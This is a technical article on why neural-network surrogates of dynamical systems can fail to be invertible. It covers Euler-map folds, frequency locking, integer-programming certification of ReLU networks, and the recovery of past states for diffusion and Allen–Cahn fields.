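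Euler's method with step τ sends (x, y) to the state (X, Y) with

X = x + τ(a + x²y − (b + 1)x)

Y = y + τ(bx − x²y).

The Euler map begins to oscillate at a lower b than the true reaction does. Its Jacobian determinant at the steady state is 1 + τ(b − 2) + τ², which is greater than 1 when b exceeds 2 − τ. With the step τ = 0.15 that Cui and colleagues use, the steady state becomes unstable at b = 1.85. For b between 1.85 and 2, a small disturbance from the steady state grows under the Euler map but dies out in the true reaction.

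To find the preimages of (X, Y), add the two equations. The terms in x²y and bx cancel, which leaves

y = X + Y − τa − (1 − τ)x.

Substituting this into the equation for X gives the cubic

τ(1 − τ)x³ + τ(τa − X − Y)x² + (τb + τ − 1)x + (X − τa) = 0.

Each real root x gives exactly one y, so a state has one or three preimages, apart from borderline cases where two merge. States on the attractor have three if both concentrations are positive there and τ(b + 1) is below 1, which at τ = 0.15 holds for every b up to 5.67. Under these conditions, the equation for X shows that X is larger than τa, so the constant term of the cubic is positive and the product of the three roots is negative. One root is the x value of the previous state on the attractor, which is positive, so the other two roots must have opposite signs. They give one extra preimage with positive x and one with negative x.

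For b = 2.1, the steady state (1, 2.1) has the extra preimages (4.10, −0.53) and (−1.63, 4.33). Each contains a negative concentration, so a chemist could discard both. The extra preimages of points on the attractor form two more closed curves, and the map sends all three curves onto the attractor in a single step. Cui and colleagues plot these curves and show that they do not touch at low b.

### How the attractor reaches the fold

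Setting the determinant of the Euler map's Jacobian to zero gives the critical curve J₀ for a = 1:

y = (1 − τ)x/2 − (1 − τ(b + 1))/(2τx).

It has one branch with positive x and one with negative x. For τ = 0.15 and b = 2.1, the right-hand branch enters the region of positive concentrations at x = 2.05 and rises from there. A large oscillation crosses this branch because x peaks after the reaction has used up much of y.

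As b rises, the cycle grows and the fold moves inward. At b = 3, the right-hand branch enters the positive region at x = 1.77. Cui and colleagues show the attractor first touching J₀ and then crossing it. At the point of contact, a state on the attractor and the extra preimage of its successor are the same point, so the curve of extra preimages also touches the attractor there. After the crossing, that curve intersects the attractor, and the formerly spurious preimages mix with those on the attractor. They write that the predicted dynamics is then unphysical, not merely inaccurate. As in Lorenz's map, the crossing makes cusps and loops possible.

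A smaller step moves the fold away. The following values are for b = 2, where the steady state is (1, 2).

| Step τ | x at which J₀ enters the positive region | Extra preimages of the steady state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | (3.75, 0.08) and (−0.89, 3.32) |
| 0.15 | 2.08 | (4.01, −0.56) and (−1.66, 4.26) |
| 0.05 | 4.23 | (5.65, −2.41) and (−3.54, 6.31) |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | (11.06, −7.96) and (−9.04, 11.94) |

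At τ = 0.3, both concentrations are positive in one of the extra preimages, so a chemist could no longer rule it out as physically impossible. For short steps, the distance to the fold is roughly proportional to 1/√τ, so making the step four times shorter only doubles the distance.

Cui and colleagues trained one network with b as an additional input and another with τ. Both networks use rectified linear units, so their critical curves are made of straight pieces. The network with τ as an input is invertible over larger regions when the steps are shorter, as is the Euler map.

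### Inherited folds and folds made by fitting

This agreement is unsurprising, because Cui and colleagues trained the network to approximate the Euler map rather than the reaction's true flow map. A perfect fit would have reproduced the Euler map's folds and its false oscillation between b = 1.85 and b = 2. The experiment shows that a network can learn folds from its data, but it is much weaker evidence that networks create folds when the data come from a real reaction.

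One detail suggests that fitting changed the folds. At b = 2.1, Cui and colleagues divide the network's attractor into four arcs. States on two of the arcs have three preimages each. For states on the two arcs in between, they found only one preimage in the region they plotted. At the boundaries between the two kinds of arc, two of the three preimages, both off the attractor, merge on J₀ and disappear.

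The Euler map cannot do this because its two extra preimages have x of opposite sign, so one of them would have to pass through x = 0 before they could meet. The map sends every state with x = 0 to X = τa, a value X never takes on the attractor. The network therefore folds the plane differently from the map it approximates. The difference may matter little for forecasts, since these folds lie off the attractor, possibly where the network had few training states.

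Training the same network on an accurate numerical solution of the reaction, with both concentrations as inputs, would be a cleaner test. The true flow map has no folds, so any fold in the network would come from fitting. Retraining from other random initial weights would show whether the fold moves, and adding data around it would show whether it was an artefact of sparse sampling. The Van der Pol networks in the same study, which learned from solved trajectories, come closer to this design. Measurements such as the copper data also contain no Euler step, although a fold in a network fitted to them could still come from unrecorded variables.

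### Frequency locking

Even without a fold, a learned map can get the motion along a limit cycle wrong. Let T be the period of the cycle, and let the phase θ be the time since the trajectory passed some reference state, divided by T. The exact flow map then advances every phase by the same amount:

θ → θ + τ/T.

In this coordinate the map is a uniform rotation. If τ/T is a fraction p/q in lowest terms, every state on the cycle returns after q steps. If τ/T is irrational, the states never repeat and gradually fill the cycle. No state on the cycle attracts others in either case, because the rotation preserves all differences in phase. If the period changes slightly, states that repeated no longer return exactly after q steps.

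A learned map advances some phases a little too far and others not far enough. Suppose that its rule on the cycle is

θ → θ + ω + 0.001 sin(26πθ),

where ω is its average advance without the ripple. The error is at most a thousandth of a turn. If ω is exactly 1/13, the sine has the same value after every step. A phase where it is zero therefore returns after 13 steps, and where the sine has a downward slope, nearby phases move toward it. The gap shrinks by about 8 percent per step and to a third of its size over one turn. The same thing happens for every ω within 0.001 of 1/13. A model whose cycle should take anywhere from 12.83 to 13.17 steps thus takes exactly 13 on average, and its rollouts end on 13 points.

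This is frequency locking, which physicists know from coupled oscillators. *Points of convergence* (2023) traces its simplest mathematical model to a family of circle maps that Vladimir Arnold introduced in 1961. In the parameter regions called Arnold tongues, all but finitely many starting phases tend to a stable periodic cycle. The exceptions include the points of an unstable cycle, which lie between the attracting points. In a map of the plane, these unstable points become saddle points on the invariant circle, as *The necessity of the sausage-string structure for mode-locking regions of piecewise-linear maps* (2023) describes.

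How easily a map locks depends on the shape of its error. To a first approximation, locking onto q points requires a component of the error that repeats q times around the cycle, because the other components average out over q steps. A smooth error has little of this component when q is large. The kinks in a network of rectified linear units produce such components at every q, though they weaken as q grows. In piecewise-linear maps, the parameter regions where locking occurs, called tongues, are also usually shaped like a string of sausages, so locking can disappear and then return as the parameters change.

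*Pathologies of Neural Networks As Models of Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (2021), a conference talk, reported locking in a network that approximated the discrete-time Brusselator. In one example, the network returned to its starting state after 13 steps, so joining successive states with lines gave a 13-sided polygon. If those 13 steps made one turn around the cycle, each step was about half a time unit, since the Brusselator's period near the onset of oscillation is 2π.

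Such a forecast can look good for a long time, because the 13 points may lie close to the true cycle and the period may be nearly right. But if the true cycle takes 13.17 steps, the forecast gains 0.17 steps per cycle and is half a cycle ahead after about 38 cycles. The locked model also loses information about the starting phase. Two reactions that start at different points of the cycle should stay the same time apart, but the model can pull both to the same attracting point.

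One can detect locking by measuring the average advance per step while changing a parameter slightly. *Isochronous and period-doubling diagrams for symplectic maps of the plane* (2024) explains that the graph of this average is flat wherever a circle map is locked. The period of a differential equation's limit cycle normally changes with the parameter, so its graph should have no flat sections.

Locking in a fitted map sometimes reflects the real dynamics. In 1994 Farber and Lapedes, with Kevrekidis and others, fitted a network to Poincaré sections of heat convection in a fluid, using data from a region where the experiment itself was locked. The physical system had more than one frequency there, and the network correctly reproduced the locking. By contrast, a single limit cycle in a system whose equations do not change with time has only one frequency of its own, so its fitted map can lock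 only to the sampling frequency.

An invertible architecture does not prevent the wrong bifurcations, as the 2021 talk also notes. The slope of the rippled rule above never falls below 0.918, so the rule is invertible for all values of ω, locked or not. One of the talk's remedies is to train the flow map on data with varying time steps, then differentiate it with respect to the step to recover the rate of change. This converged to the true differential equations in a number of test cases.

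### What data from an attractor leave undetermined

Locking concerns motion along the cycle, where the network at least has data. How the map treats states beside the cycle is a different matter. Suppose that all the training states lie on a cycle of radius 1, and that near this cycle the true map multiplies the deviation r − 1 by 0.37 in each step. A network that has learned the rule

r → 1 + k(r − 1)

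fits the data perfectly for every k, because r − 1 is zero at every training state. With k = 1.1 a rollout leaves the cycle after the smallest error. With k = −0.5 it returns, but jumps from one side to the other, and the determinant has the wrong sign. With k = 0 the map collapses the neighbourhood onto the cycle, and the whole cycle belongs to J₀. The data do not even determine whether the map is locally invertible at the training states themselves.

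The initial weights determine how the learned map behaves in directions along which the training data never vary. *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* also covers directions along which the data vary only a little, and gives an exact formula for the linear case. The initial error in a direction shrinks as exp(−s²t/(mn)), where s is the data's singular value in that direction (a measure of how far the training states spread along it), t is the training time, m is the number of examples and n is the number of variables. A direction in which the data spread a tenth as far therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn. If the training data are a few short transients near a strongly attracting cycle, much of the initial error may remain when training stops.

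To keep leftover eigenvalues from making rollouts unstable, the paper proposes either starting from matrices whose eigenvalues cannot exceed 1 in magnitude or projecting the model onto the directions that the data cover. It also explains why adding random noise to the training states often makes models more stable. The noise spreads the states in every direction, so training erases the initial weights along all of them.

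This remedy makes the learned map harder to invert. In directions without real data, noise drives the learned matrix toward zero on average, so it removes the instability by erasing the information that a backward step would need. It also shrinks the dynamics in the directions that the network does learn, by half where signal and noise are equally strong. For a model that learns rates of change, the paper finds that noise drives the unlearned rates toward −1/Δt, where Δt is the time between the paired states. One Euler step of that length also gives zero, while exact integration would give a factor of e⁻¹ (about 0.37) and remain invertible.

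These formulas hold for linear systems, but experiments on nonlinear ones support the same conclusion. Ribes, in *A toy model to investigate stability of AI-based dynamical systems*, found that networks trained on a single orbit easily reproduced Lorenz's three-variable system of 1963 but became unstable on an extension of it to more variables, and did so more often as the number of variables rose. *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity* (2026) used training data from only one of the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor. The resulting model's Jacobians were not accurate over the whole attractor, so their determinants could not be used to test invertibility on the other lobe.

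Networks sometimes extrapolate well. Farber and colleagues used an implicit integrator to train one on 240 states from the limit cycle of the Van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit model. The training data included no states from inside the cycle, yet the network placed an unstable steady state there and gave both of its eigenvalues the correct, positive sign. Part of this success was guaranteed, because any smooth differential equation in the plane that has a closed trajectory must have a steady state inside it. The network still had to extrapolate the steady state's location and eigenvalues, but one success does not show how often this works.

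*Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) gives conditions for a learned model to stay on an attractor. The model must closely match the true system's slopes as well as its values, and the true system must be structurally stable, meaning that small changes leave its qualitative behaviour intact. The Lorenz system is not structurally stable, and some of the learned models had a false limit cycle or an attracting fixed point off the true attractor. A fixed-interval map with a limit cycle is not structurally stable either. If the cycle attracts strongly enough, a close match of slopes preserves the invariant circle, but an arbitrarily small error can still lock the motion on the circle into a periodic orbit.

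*Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (2026) compares ways of building a learned model so that states near the attractor return to it faster than states along it converge. In runs with small random perturbations, two constructions designed to do this preserved the attractor 93 and 87 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a random construction. Strong contraction toward the attractor keeps forecasts on it but increases the error in a backward step.

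A more direct remedy is to train on data from beside the attractor, where available. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) trains on neighbouring states and the trajectory itself. On Lorenz data with 10 percent noise, this gave more accurate rates of change and Jacobians than training without the neighbours. The comparison models failed most clearly near the origin, where a trajectory turns toward one lobe or the other.

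## Checking a trained network for invertibility with integer programming

Better training data make a fold less likely, but guaranteeing invertibility requires examining the trained network. The guarantee has to cover every pair of states in a region, so running the network on sample states is not enough. Cui and colleagues express this check as an optimization problem that a standard solver can solve, at least for small networks of rectified linear units.

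Let N be the network and B a closed, bounded region of state space. The problem is to find the two states in B that are as far apart as possible while having the same successor:

maximize |x − y| subject to x and y in B and N(x) = N(y).

Any state paired with itself meets the constraints at distance zero, so the maximum is at least zero. If the maximum is zero, no two different states in B share a successor, and the network is invertible on B. If it is positive, the network is not invertible on B, and the solver returns two different states that share a successor. Anyone can check this pair by running the network on each state.

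Two radii describe the invertibility of a network N around a given state c. The first, r, is the radius of the largest ball around c on which N is invertible. The second, R, is the distance from c to the nearest other state with the same successor, N(c). R concerns only the reconstruction of c from N(c), whereas r covers every pair of states in the ball. The radius r never exceeds R, because a ball on which N is invertible cannot contain a second preimage of N(c).

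For the Euler map of the logistic equation with a step of 1.5, the fold is at 0.833 and the second preimage of the equilibrium x = 1 is at 0.667. Around the equilibrium, r is therefore 0.167 and R is 0.333. Cui and colleagues write that the ball of radius r just touches the critical curve J₀, as it does here. In two or more dimensions, the ball can be too small to reach J₀. The winding map (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y), for example, has no fold but sends both (0, π) and (0, −π) to (−1, 0). Around the origin, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, r is π and R is 2π. The optimization detects this kind of overlap as well as folds.

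### Turning the network into linear constraints

Solvers are very good at linear programs, which maximize a linear function subject to linear constraints. A rectified linear unit is not linear, but one extra variable that can only be 0 or 1 makes it fit. Suppose that a unit has input z and output a, and that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ut, a ≤ z − l(1 − t), with t equal to 0 or 1.

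If t = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z. Since a ≥ 0, this case requires z ≥ 0. If t = 0, the third constraint gives a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly.

The bounds l and u come from passing the range of the inputs through the network layer by layer. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between −3 and 3, a unit that computes x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 has bounds l = −8 and u = 10. When both bounds have the same sign, the unit is linear over the whole region and its value of t is known in advance.

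Tight bounds speed up the search. The solver first lets every t take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program whose maximum is an upper limit on the true maximum. It then fixes some of the t values, solves again, and discards any branch whose upper limit is no higher than the value of the best pair found so far. While a unit's t is free, its z and a can lie anywhere in a triangle above the unit's true graph. The triangle grows with the gap between l and u, so loose bounds give higher upper limits and the solver can discard fewer branches.

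The full program contains two copies of the network with the same weights, one with input x and the other with input y. Each copy has its own binary variables, and linear equations make their outputs equal. Cui and colleagues measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so a ball around c is a square in two dimensions. Two further binary variables per input select the coordinate and the sign that attain this largest difference. With n₀ inputs and n hidden units, the program has 2(n₀ + n) binary variables.

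For a fixed radius, the solver either certifies that the network is invertible on the ball or finds two distinct points in it with the same output. A network that is invertible on one ball is also invertible on every smaller ball around the same centre, so bisection can find the largest such radius, r. It starts with a radius that passes and one that fails, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and accept equations that hold only approximately. If a solver treats outputs that differ by δ as equal, an invertible network with lower Lipschitz constant m can still yield pairs up to δ/m apart. A strongly contracting network has a small m, so it needs a tighter tolerance before a small positive maximum distance between such pairs is evidence of non-invertibility.

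Cui and colleagues first tried the method on a network with random weights, one input, two hidden layers of ten units and one output (1-10-10-1). It was invertible within 0.157 of the input −1.8, within 0.322 of −1 and within 0.214 of −0.3. The nearest other input with the same output as −1 was 0.553 away. Each interval must end at a turning point or a flat stretch on at least one side, so unless the function has flat stretches, it turns at least three times between −1.96 and −0.08, even though the network has not been trained.

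The method also covers residual networks, which compute a change and add it to the current state, a natural design for a flow map. Cui and colleagues rewrite such a network as an ordinary one using the identity x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). If the network has a single connection from input to output, adding the inputs x and y directly to the equations that set the outputs equal would also work and would need no new binary variables.

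### The Van der Pol network and its pruned copies

The most informative test used the Van der Pol oscillator,

x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁.

Cui and colleagues simulated 1,000 trajectories of duration 0.2 from random starting states with both coordinates between −3 and 3. They trained a 2-32-32-2 network, here called A, to map the initial states to the final ones. They then made nine smaller versions of A by pruning it, which means setting a share of its weights to zero. A 2-32-32-2 network has 64 hidden units, so the integer program for checking it has 132 binary variables.

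The paper calculates how far from the origin the output of one network, A, determines the output of a pruned network, B. The calculation looks for two states that have the same output under A but outputs as different as possible under B. If the largest difference is zero, B's output is a function of A's output. This holds for all nine pruned networks up to a radius of 3.0820 around the origin. The paper does not give an invertible radius for each pruned network.

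The common value is a property of A. Where A is invertible, its output determines the state, which in turn determines the output of any other network. Where A sends two states to the same successor, a differently pruned network need not do the same. Cui and colleagues therefore give 3.0820 as the radius within which A is invertible. This covers the entire training box, but extends only about 0.08 beyond it. The published radii are all multiples of 1/256, as repeated halving would produce, which suggests a resolution of about 0.004.

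The reverse calculation shows how far B's output determines A's, and its results differ from network to network.

| Weights set to zero | Radius on which the pruned output determines A's output |
| --- | --- |
| 40 percent | 3.4609, 3.1055, 3.8555 |
| 50 percent | 3.6484, 2.6523, 3.8203 |
| 60 percent | 3.6328, 3.9727, 4.5547 |

We can also use these numbers to find where the pruned networks are invertible. If B's output determines A's within 3.0820 of the origin, then any two states there with the same output under B also have the same output under A. Since A is invertible there, the two states must be the same. Eight of the nine pruned networks are therefore invertible on the whole training box.

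The exception is one of the networks with half its weights removed. Just beyond a radius of 2.6523, two states have the same output under this network but different outputs under A. The states must therefore differ, so the pruned network is non-invertible inside the box on which A was trained. A fold is probably the cause, although the radius alone does not rule out two distant states mapping to the same output. The distance between the two states that the solver returns would distinguish these cases, because states on either side of a newly reached fold are close together.

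Liouville's formula indicates where a fold is most likely. The divergence of the Van der Pol equations is 1 − x₁², which is −8 at the left and right edges of the box. Over 0.2 time units, the exact flow map shrinks areas near the middle of those edges to about a fifth of their size, while it enlarges areas at the origin by 22 percent. It therefore takes a smaller network error to cause a fold at the edges.

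Whether the fold would affect a forecast depends on its position. The true limit cycle reaches about 2.01 in x₁ and 2.68 in x₂. The certified square of A contains the whole cycle, but the exceptional network's square misses its upper and lower tips. Rollouts may not reveal the fold, since Cui and colleagues plotted A and a pruned copy, and both settled into oscillations close to the true one.

Pruning did not generally bring folds closer. The network with the largest radius in the table had 60 percent of its weights removed, though three networks per pruning level are too few to establish a trend.

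### Why large networks are out of reach

All these networks have one or two inputs. To measure running time, Cui and colleagues generated residual networks that are invertible by design, with one hidden layer, and varied their size and the radius. They stopped any run after 30 minutes and compared median times. The number of inputs affected running time more than the number of hidden units did, which is a problem for models of spatial fields, where each grid point adds at least one input. The encoding also requires piecewise-linear units, so it does not directly apply to networks with smooth units such as tanh.

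A better solver would help, but the problem is hard in itself. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that deciding whether a single layer of rectified linear units never maps two different inputs to the same output is coNP-complete. This means that no algorithm can decide it in polynomial time for all layers unless P = NP. They also found an algorithm whose running time grows as (d + 1)ᵈ for d input variables, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the layer. The factor (d + 1)ᵈ is 9 for two input variables and about 26 billion for ten.

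A network is injective, meaning that it sends different inputs to different outputs, if every layer is injective. Checking each layer separately doesn't work for an ordinary flow-map network. The Van der Pol network's last layer, for example, maps 32 numbers to two, so it cannot be injective on all possible inputs. The whole network can still be invertible, because the earlier layers produce only some of those inputs.

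*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that having few inputs does not remove the difficulty for deeper networks. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm for networks with two or more hidden layers can confine the exponential growth in running time to a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. It is still possible to list all the regions on which a network is linear. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n units each has at most on the order of n^(kd) such regions. This bound is about a million for the Van der Pol network, which a computer can handle, but it would be about 10³⁰ with ten inputs instead of two.

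Recent work on verification has not removed this barrier. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports considerable progress in complete verifiers, which either prove a property or find a counterexample, but says that difficult properties often remain infeasible to verify with reasonable computing budgets. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the hard cases do not depend on finely tuned weights. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even when random noise perturbs every weight. That theorem concerns upper limits on a network's output rather than invertibility, and it does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

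A general verifier could still check invertibility by treating the two copies as one network with twice as many inputs. It would have to prove that the outputs differ whenever x and y are at least some distance apart. Closer pairs would need a separate argument, such as a bound on the network's slopes, because their outputs can be arbitrarily similar even when the network is invertible.

### Cheaper checks and their blind spots

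The quickest check is to calculate the Jacobian determinant on a grid of states. If the determinant has opposite signs at two grid points, the critical curve passes between them. Cui and colleagues used such a grid to confirm their Van der Pol results, and the certified squares touched the critical curves.

However, a grid of positive values does not exclude a fold between the points. Zhao, Zhou and Liao (2026), in *Certified folding-free deformable image registration*, construct a map whose determinant varies along one side of a grid cell as

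(1 − 20s/11)(1 − 4s/3),

where s runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 at the start, 1/33 in the middle and 3/11 at the end, but negative between s = 0.55 and s = 0.75. The problem also arises in practice. Zhao and colleagues study maps that align brain scans, where the usual check calculates the determinant only at grid points. They replaced it with a test that bounds the determinant throughout each cell and accounts for rounding errors. In every map from the widely used program ANTs SyN, the new test found cells where the determinant was not positive everywhere, typically about ten per map, which the usual check had missed. In a network of rectified linear units, the determinant is constant on each linear piece, so a grid can likewise miss a piece that fits between its points.

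Even if a network's Jacobian determinant is positive everywhere, distant points can still map to the same output. In Gao's counterexamples, a typical point can have arbitrarily many preimages if complex numbers are allowed. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Moonshine*, show that a restricted architecture can rule out such overlaps. A network with n inputs, n outputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) units is injective if it has at most n + 1 hidden units and a positive determinant on the whole space. The question is open for wider networks, which include most networks in use. The determinant condition is also hard to meet, because a surrogate trained on a box may well have a negative determinant far outside it.

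A positive determinant throughout a region, combined with a check of the region's boundary, can prove that a map is invertible there. In the plane, if the determinant is positive throughout a square, the number of preimages a point has inside the square equals the number of times the image of the square's edge winds around that point. If that image is a closed curve that does not cross itself, it winds around any point at most once, so no point has two preimages inside. The same idea works in higher dimensions, and Zhao and colleagues use a special case of it. Their maps leave the boundary fixed, so a positive determinant in every cell proves that the whole map is invertible. A flow map moves the boundary, so a surrogate would also need a check that the boundary's image does not cross itself.

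One can also search for second preimages directly by picking a state, calculating its successor, and running a numerical root solver from many starting points to find other states with that successor. Cui and colleagues did this for their Brusselator network and found the same nearest extra preimage as the integer program. The search needs only evaluations and derivatives of the network, so it can be applied to networks with smooth units and to larger models. Finding a second preimage proves that the network is non-invertible, but the solver can miss one if it starts in the wrong places, so an unsuccessful search does not prove invertibility.

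Some fast tests can prove invertibility but not disprove it. If a surrogate has the form x + g(x) and g has a Lipschitz constant below 1 on a convex region, the surrogate is invertible there, by the same inequality as for short Euler steps. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes a method for computing guaranteed upper bounds on such constants over a given region, in time that grows linearly with the network's depth.

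This test can reject even a perfect surrogate. The frictionless oscillator's exact flow map is invertible for every τ, but its difference from the identity has Lipschitz constant 2 sin(τ/2), which reaches 1 after a sixth of a period. The exact Van der Pol map that the network is trained to approximate also fails the test. At the state (2, 3), a small increase in x₁ lowers the value of x₂ after 0.2 time units by about 1.15 times that increase, so the exact change g has a Lipschitz constant above 1. Even the tightest bound on that constant could not certify the map in these coordinates. Rescaling the variables or splitting the step into shorter ones may help.

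### Conclusions that survive a bounded error

A surrogate that fails these checks can still support some conclusions about the true system. In *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*, Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow assume only that the true map is continuous and sends a bounded region into its own interior, and that a piecewise-linear network stays within an error ρ of the true map everywhere in that region, so neither map has to be invertible.

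A simple example shows why we can't expect exact conclusions. Take a function that is 0 up to x = 1/2, then rises with slope 2 until it reaches a height θ, and stays constant after that. With θ = 1 it has two fixed points, 0 and 1. If θ is slightly smaller, only 0 remains, and if it is slightly larger, there are three fixed points. A network can therefore approximate the function with θ = 1 to within an arbitrarily small error and still have the wrong number of fixed points.

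An alternative is to record the dynamics more coarsely. The network divides the region into cells on which it is linear, and an arrow runs from each cell to every cell that its image might reach. Cells that can reach one another along the arrows form groups in which motion may recur. These groups, with arrows showing how states can move between them, make up a Morse graph. Each group also has a Conley index, a topological quantity that describes how the map carries states into and out of the group's neighbourhood. A nontrivial index proves that the neighbourhood contains an invariant set, while a trivial one doesn't settle whether it does.

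The main theorem states that if ρ is small enough, the true map's coarse structure can be recovered from the network's graph by merging groups where necessary, and so can the true indices. In the example with θ slightly above 1, the network has separate groups at 1 and θ where the true function has only one fixed point. Merging them gives the correct structure. The merged group has a trivial index, which fits a fixed point that a tiny change in the function can remove.

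The theorem gives no value for ρ, and the three mathematicians see no way to derive a sharp one from finite data at this level of generality. A user would also need a bound on the error at every state, but tests measure the error at only some states. If a network has learned a coarse Euler map with a false invariant circle, its error may be too large for the theorem to apply, and the graph could then reproduce the false circle.

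The coarse description also hides some errors. For example, a ring of cells around a limit cycle can form a single group whether the motion on the cycle is a uniform rotation or has locked onto 13 points. The arrows show only where states may go, so a Morse graph can support a claim about long-term behaviour but cannot determine which of several preimages was the true past state.

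## Recovering past states: Allen–Cahn fields and GraphCast weather forecasts

Engineers sometimes want to know a deformed part's original shape, and forecasters often want a better estimate of yesterday's atmosphere. Both have to infer an earlier state from later data. They can invert a surrogate model, search for an initial state whose forecast fits the observations, or train a separate model to predict the past from the present. A second preimage causes a different error in each method. For example, the Euler map of the logistic equation with a step of 1.5 sends populations of both 2/3 and 1 to 1.

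Inverting the surrogate N means solving N(x) = y for the past state x. For y = 1, a numerical root solver returns either 2/3 or 1, depending on its starting point. Both values solve the equation exactly, so the residual can't be used to identify the false one.

The search for an initial state x minimizes the misfit ½|N(x) − y|², where N is the surrogate. It lowers the misfit by taking small steps against the gradient Jᵀ(N(x) − y), where Jᵀ is the transposed Jacobian of N. For y = 1, a search that starts below the fold at 0.833 ends at 2/3, and one that starts above it ends at 1, both with zero misfit. A fold can also stop the search early. The map's largest value is 1.042, so if measurement error turns y into 1.05, the search halts at the fold, where the Jacobian is zero.

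Later observations can't distinguish two initial states that the surrogate maps to the same successor. Its forecasts from both are identical from then on, so both states fit the later data equally well. Distinguishing them requires information about the initial state itself, such as a direct measurement or knowledge of which states are plausible.

A network trained to predict earlier states from later ones needs no inverse. But if it minimizes squared error, it learns the average of the earlier states that lead to each later one. Suppose the training data come from the Euler map, and 2/3 and 1 precede 1 equally often. The network then returns 5/6, which is where the fold lies, and one Euler step takes 5/6 to 1.042 instead of 1. A generative model, which draws random samples of possible pasts, can return 2/3 and 1 separately, but 2/3 is still wrong because the differential equation does not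 take 2/3 to 1. Training on accurate simulations or measurements avoids this error, as long as the training does not use the surrogate's own forecasts.

### When an invertible map is useless backwards

A map can have exactly one preimage for every state it reaches and still be of no use for reconstructing the past. Diffusion is the standard example. In one dimension, a diffusing quantity u obeys

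∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

where ν sets the speed of diffusion. A wave sin(kx) keeps its shape under this equation, while its amplitude shrinks by the factor exp(−νk²t). The wavenumber k is larger for finer waves. Dividing each final amplitude by its factor recovers the initial amplitude exactly, so no two initial fields lead to the same final field. The division also magnifies any error in the final field. The following values are for ν = 0.1 and t = 1.

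| Wavenumber k | Factor that multiplies the amplitude | Initial error caused by a final error of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

On a grid, the lower Lipschitz constant of this map is the factor for the finest wave the grid can hold. This constant is positive, but it approaches zero as the grid gets finer. Mathematicians call such an inversion ill-conditioned. Networks that are invertible by construction can have the same problem.

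Rounding in computer arithmetic can make this near-loss of information complete. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits. A wave with k = 20 shrinks from an amplitude of 1 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to change the stored values of a field of ordinary size. Two initial fields that differ only in this wave can therefore produce identical final fields on a computer, although the exact map gives different ones.

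Better measurements help only a little. If the initial waves have amplitudes of about 1 and the final state is measured with an error of 0.001, the reconstruction is more accurate than guessing zero only up to k = 8. Making the measurements a million times more accurate extends this to k = 14.

A gradient search avoids the error of 22 but doesn't recover the wave. Each step corrects an amplitude at a rate proportional to the square of its factor, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for k = 10, so after any realistic number of steps the amplitude is still close to its starting guess. The forecast can fit the observations almost perfectly even though the fine detail in the reconstruction comes from the guess.

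The search also depends on the surrogate's slopes, which can be wrong even when its forecasts are good. With the rippled map 0.2x + 0.01 sin(50x), for example, a search can end at a past state 0.0425 away from the true one, more than four times the map's largest forecast error.

Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, call inaccurate slopes a central failure of surrogates trained only on values. They instead train the network to match randomly sampled rows of the true solver's Jacobian as well as the solver's output. They tested this on a substance carried by a flow while it diffuses, and on a model of turbulent flow. Forecasts improved with all three network designs they tested, and reconstructions of the initial field generally improved more. They add that better slopes don't make an inverse problem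 well posed. For example, the diffusing wave's exact slope at k = 10 is 0.000045, so even a perfect surrogate would leave its past amplitude almost undetermined.

### Initial fields of the Allen–Cahn equation

The Allen–Cahn equation models how a material settles into two phases. Its state is a field φ with values near 1 in one phase and near −1 in the other, and it obeys

∂φ/∂t = ν∇²φ + φ − φ³.

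In *OCL-PDE*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this equation to compare methods for recovering an initial field from a later one. They simulated it on a periodic square with side length 2, using a 128 by 128 grid and ν = 0.0004. Each simulation started from a smooth random field, scaled to a maximum magnitude of 1, and ran until t = 4. Given only the final fields, the methods had to reconstruct the initial fields of 20 simulations not used in training.

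The difficulty is easiest to see without the diffusion term. Each point then follows φ′ = φ − φ³, whose exact solution is

φ(t) = φ₀eᵗ / √(1 + φ₀²(e²ᵗ − 1)).

Starting values of 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.99950 and 0.99991 at t = 4, so a difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.0004. Near zero, differences grow instead, and starting values of 0.01 and −0.01 become 0.48 and −0.48. The final field therefore shows clearly which regions belong to which phase, but only faint traces of the initial pattern remain inside each region. Adding the diffusion term weakens the finest of those traces further.

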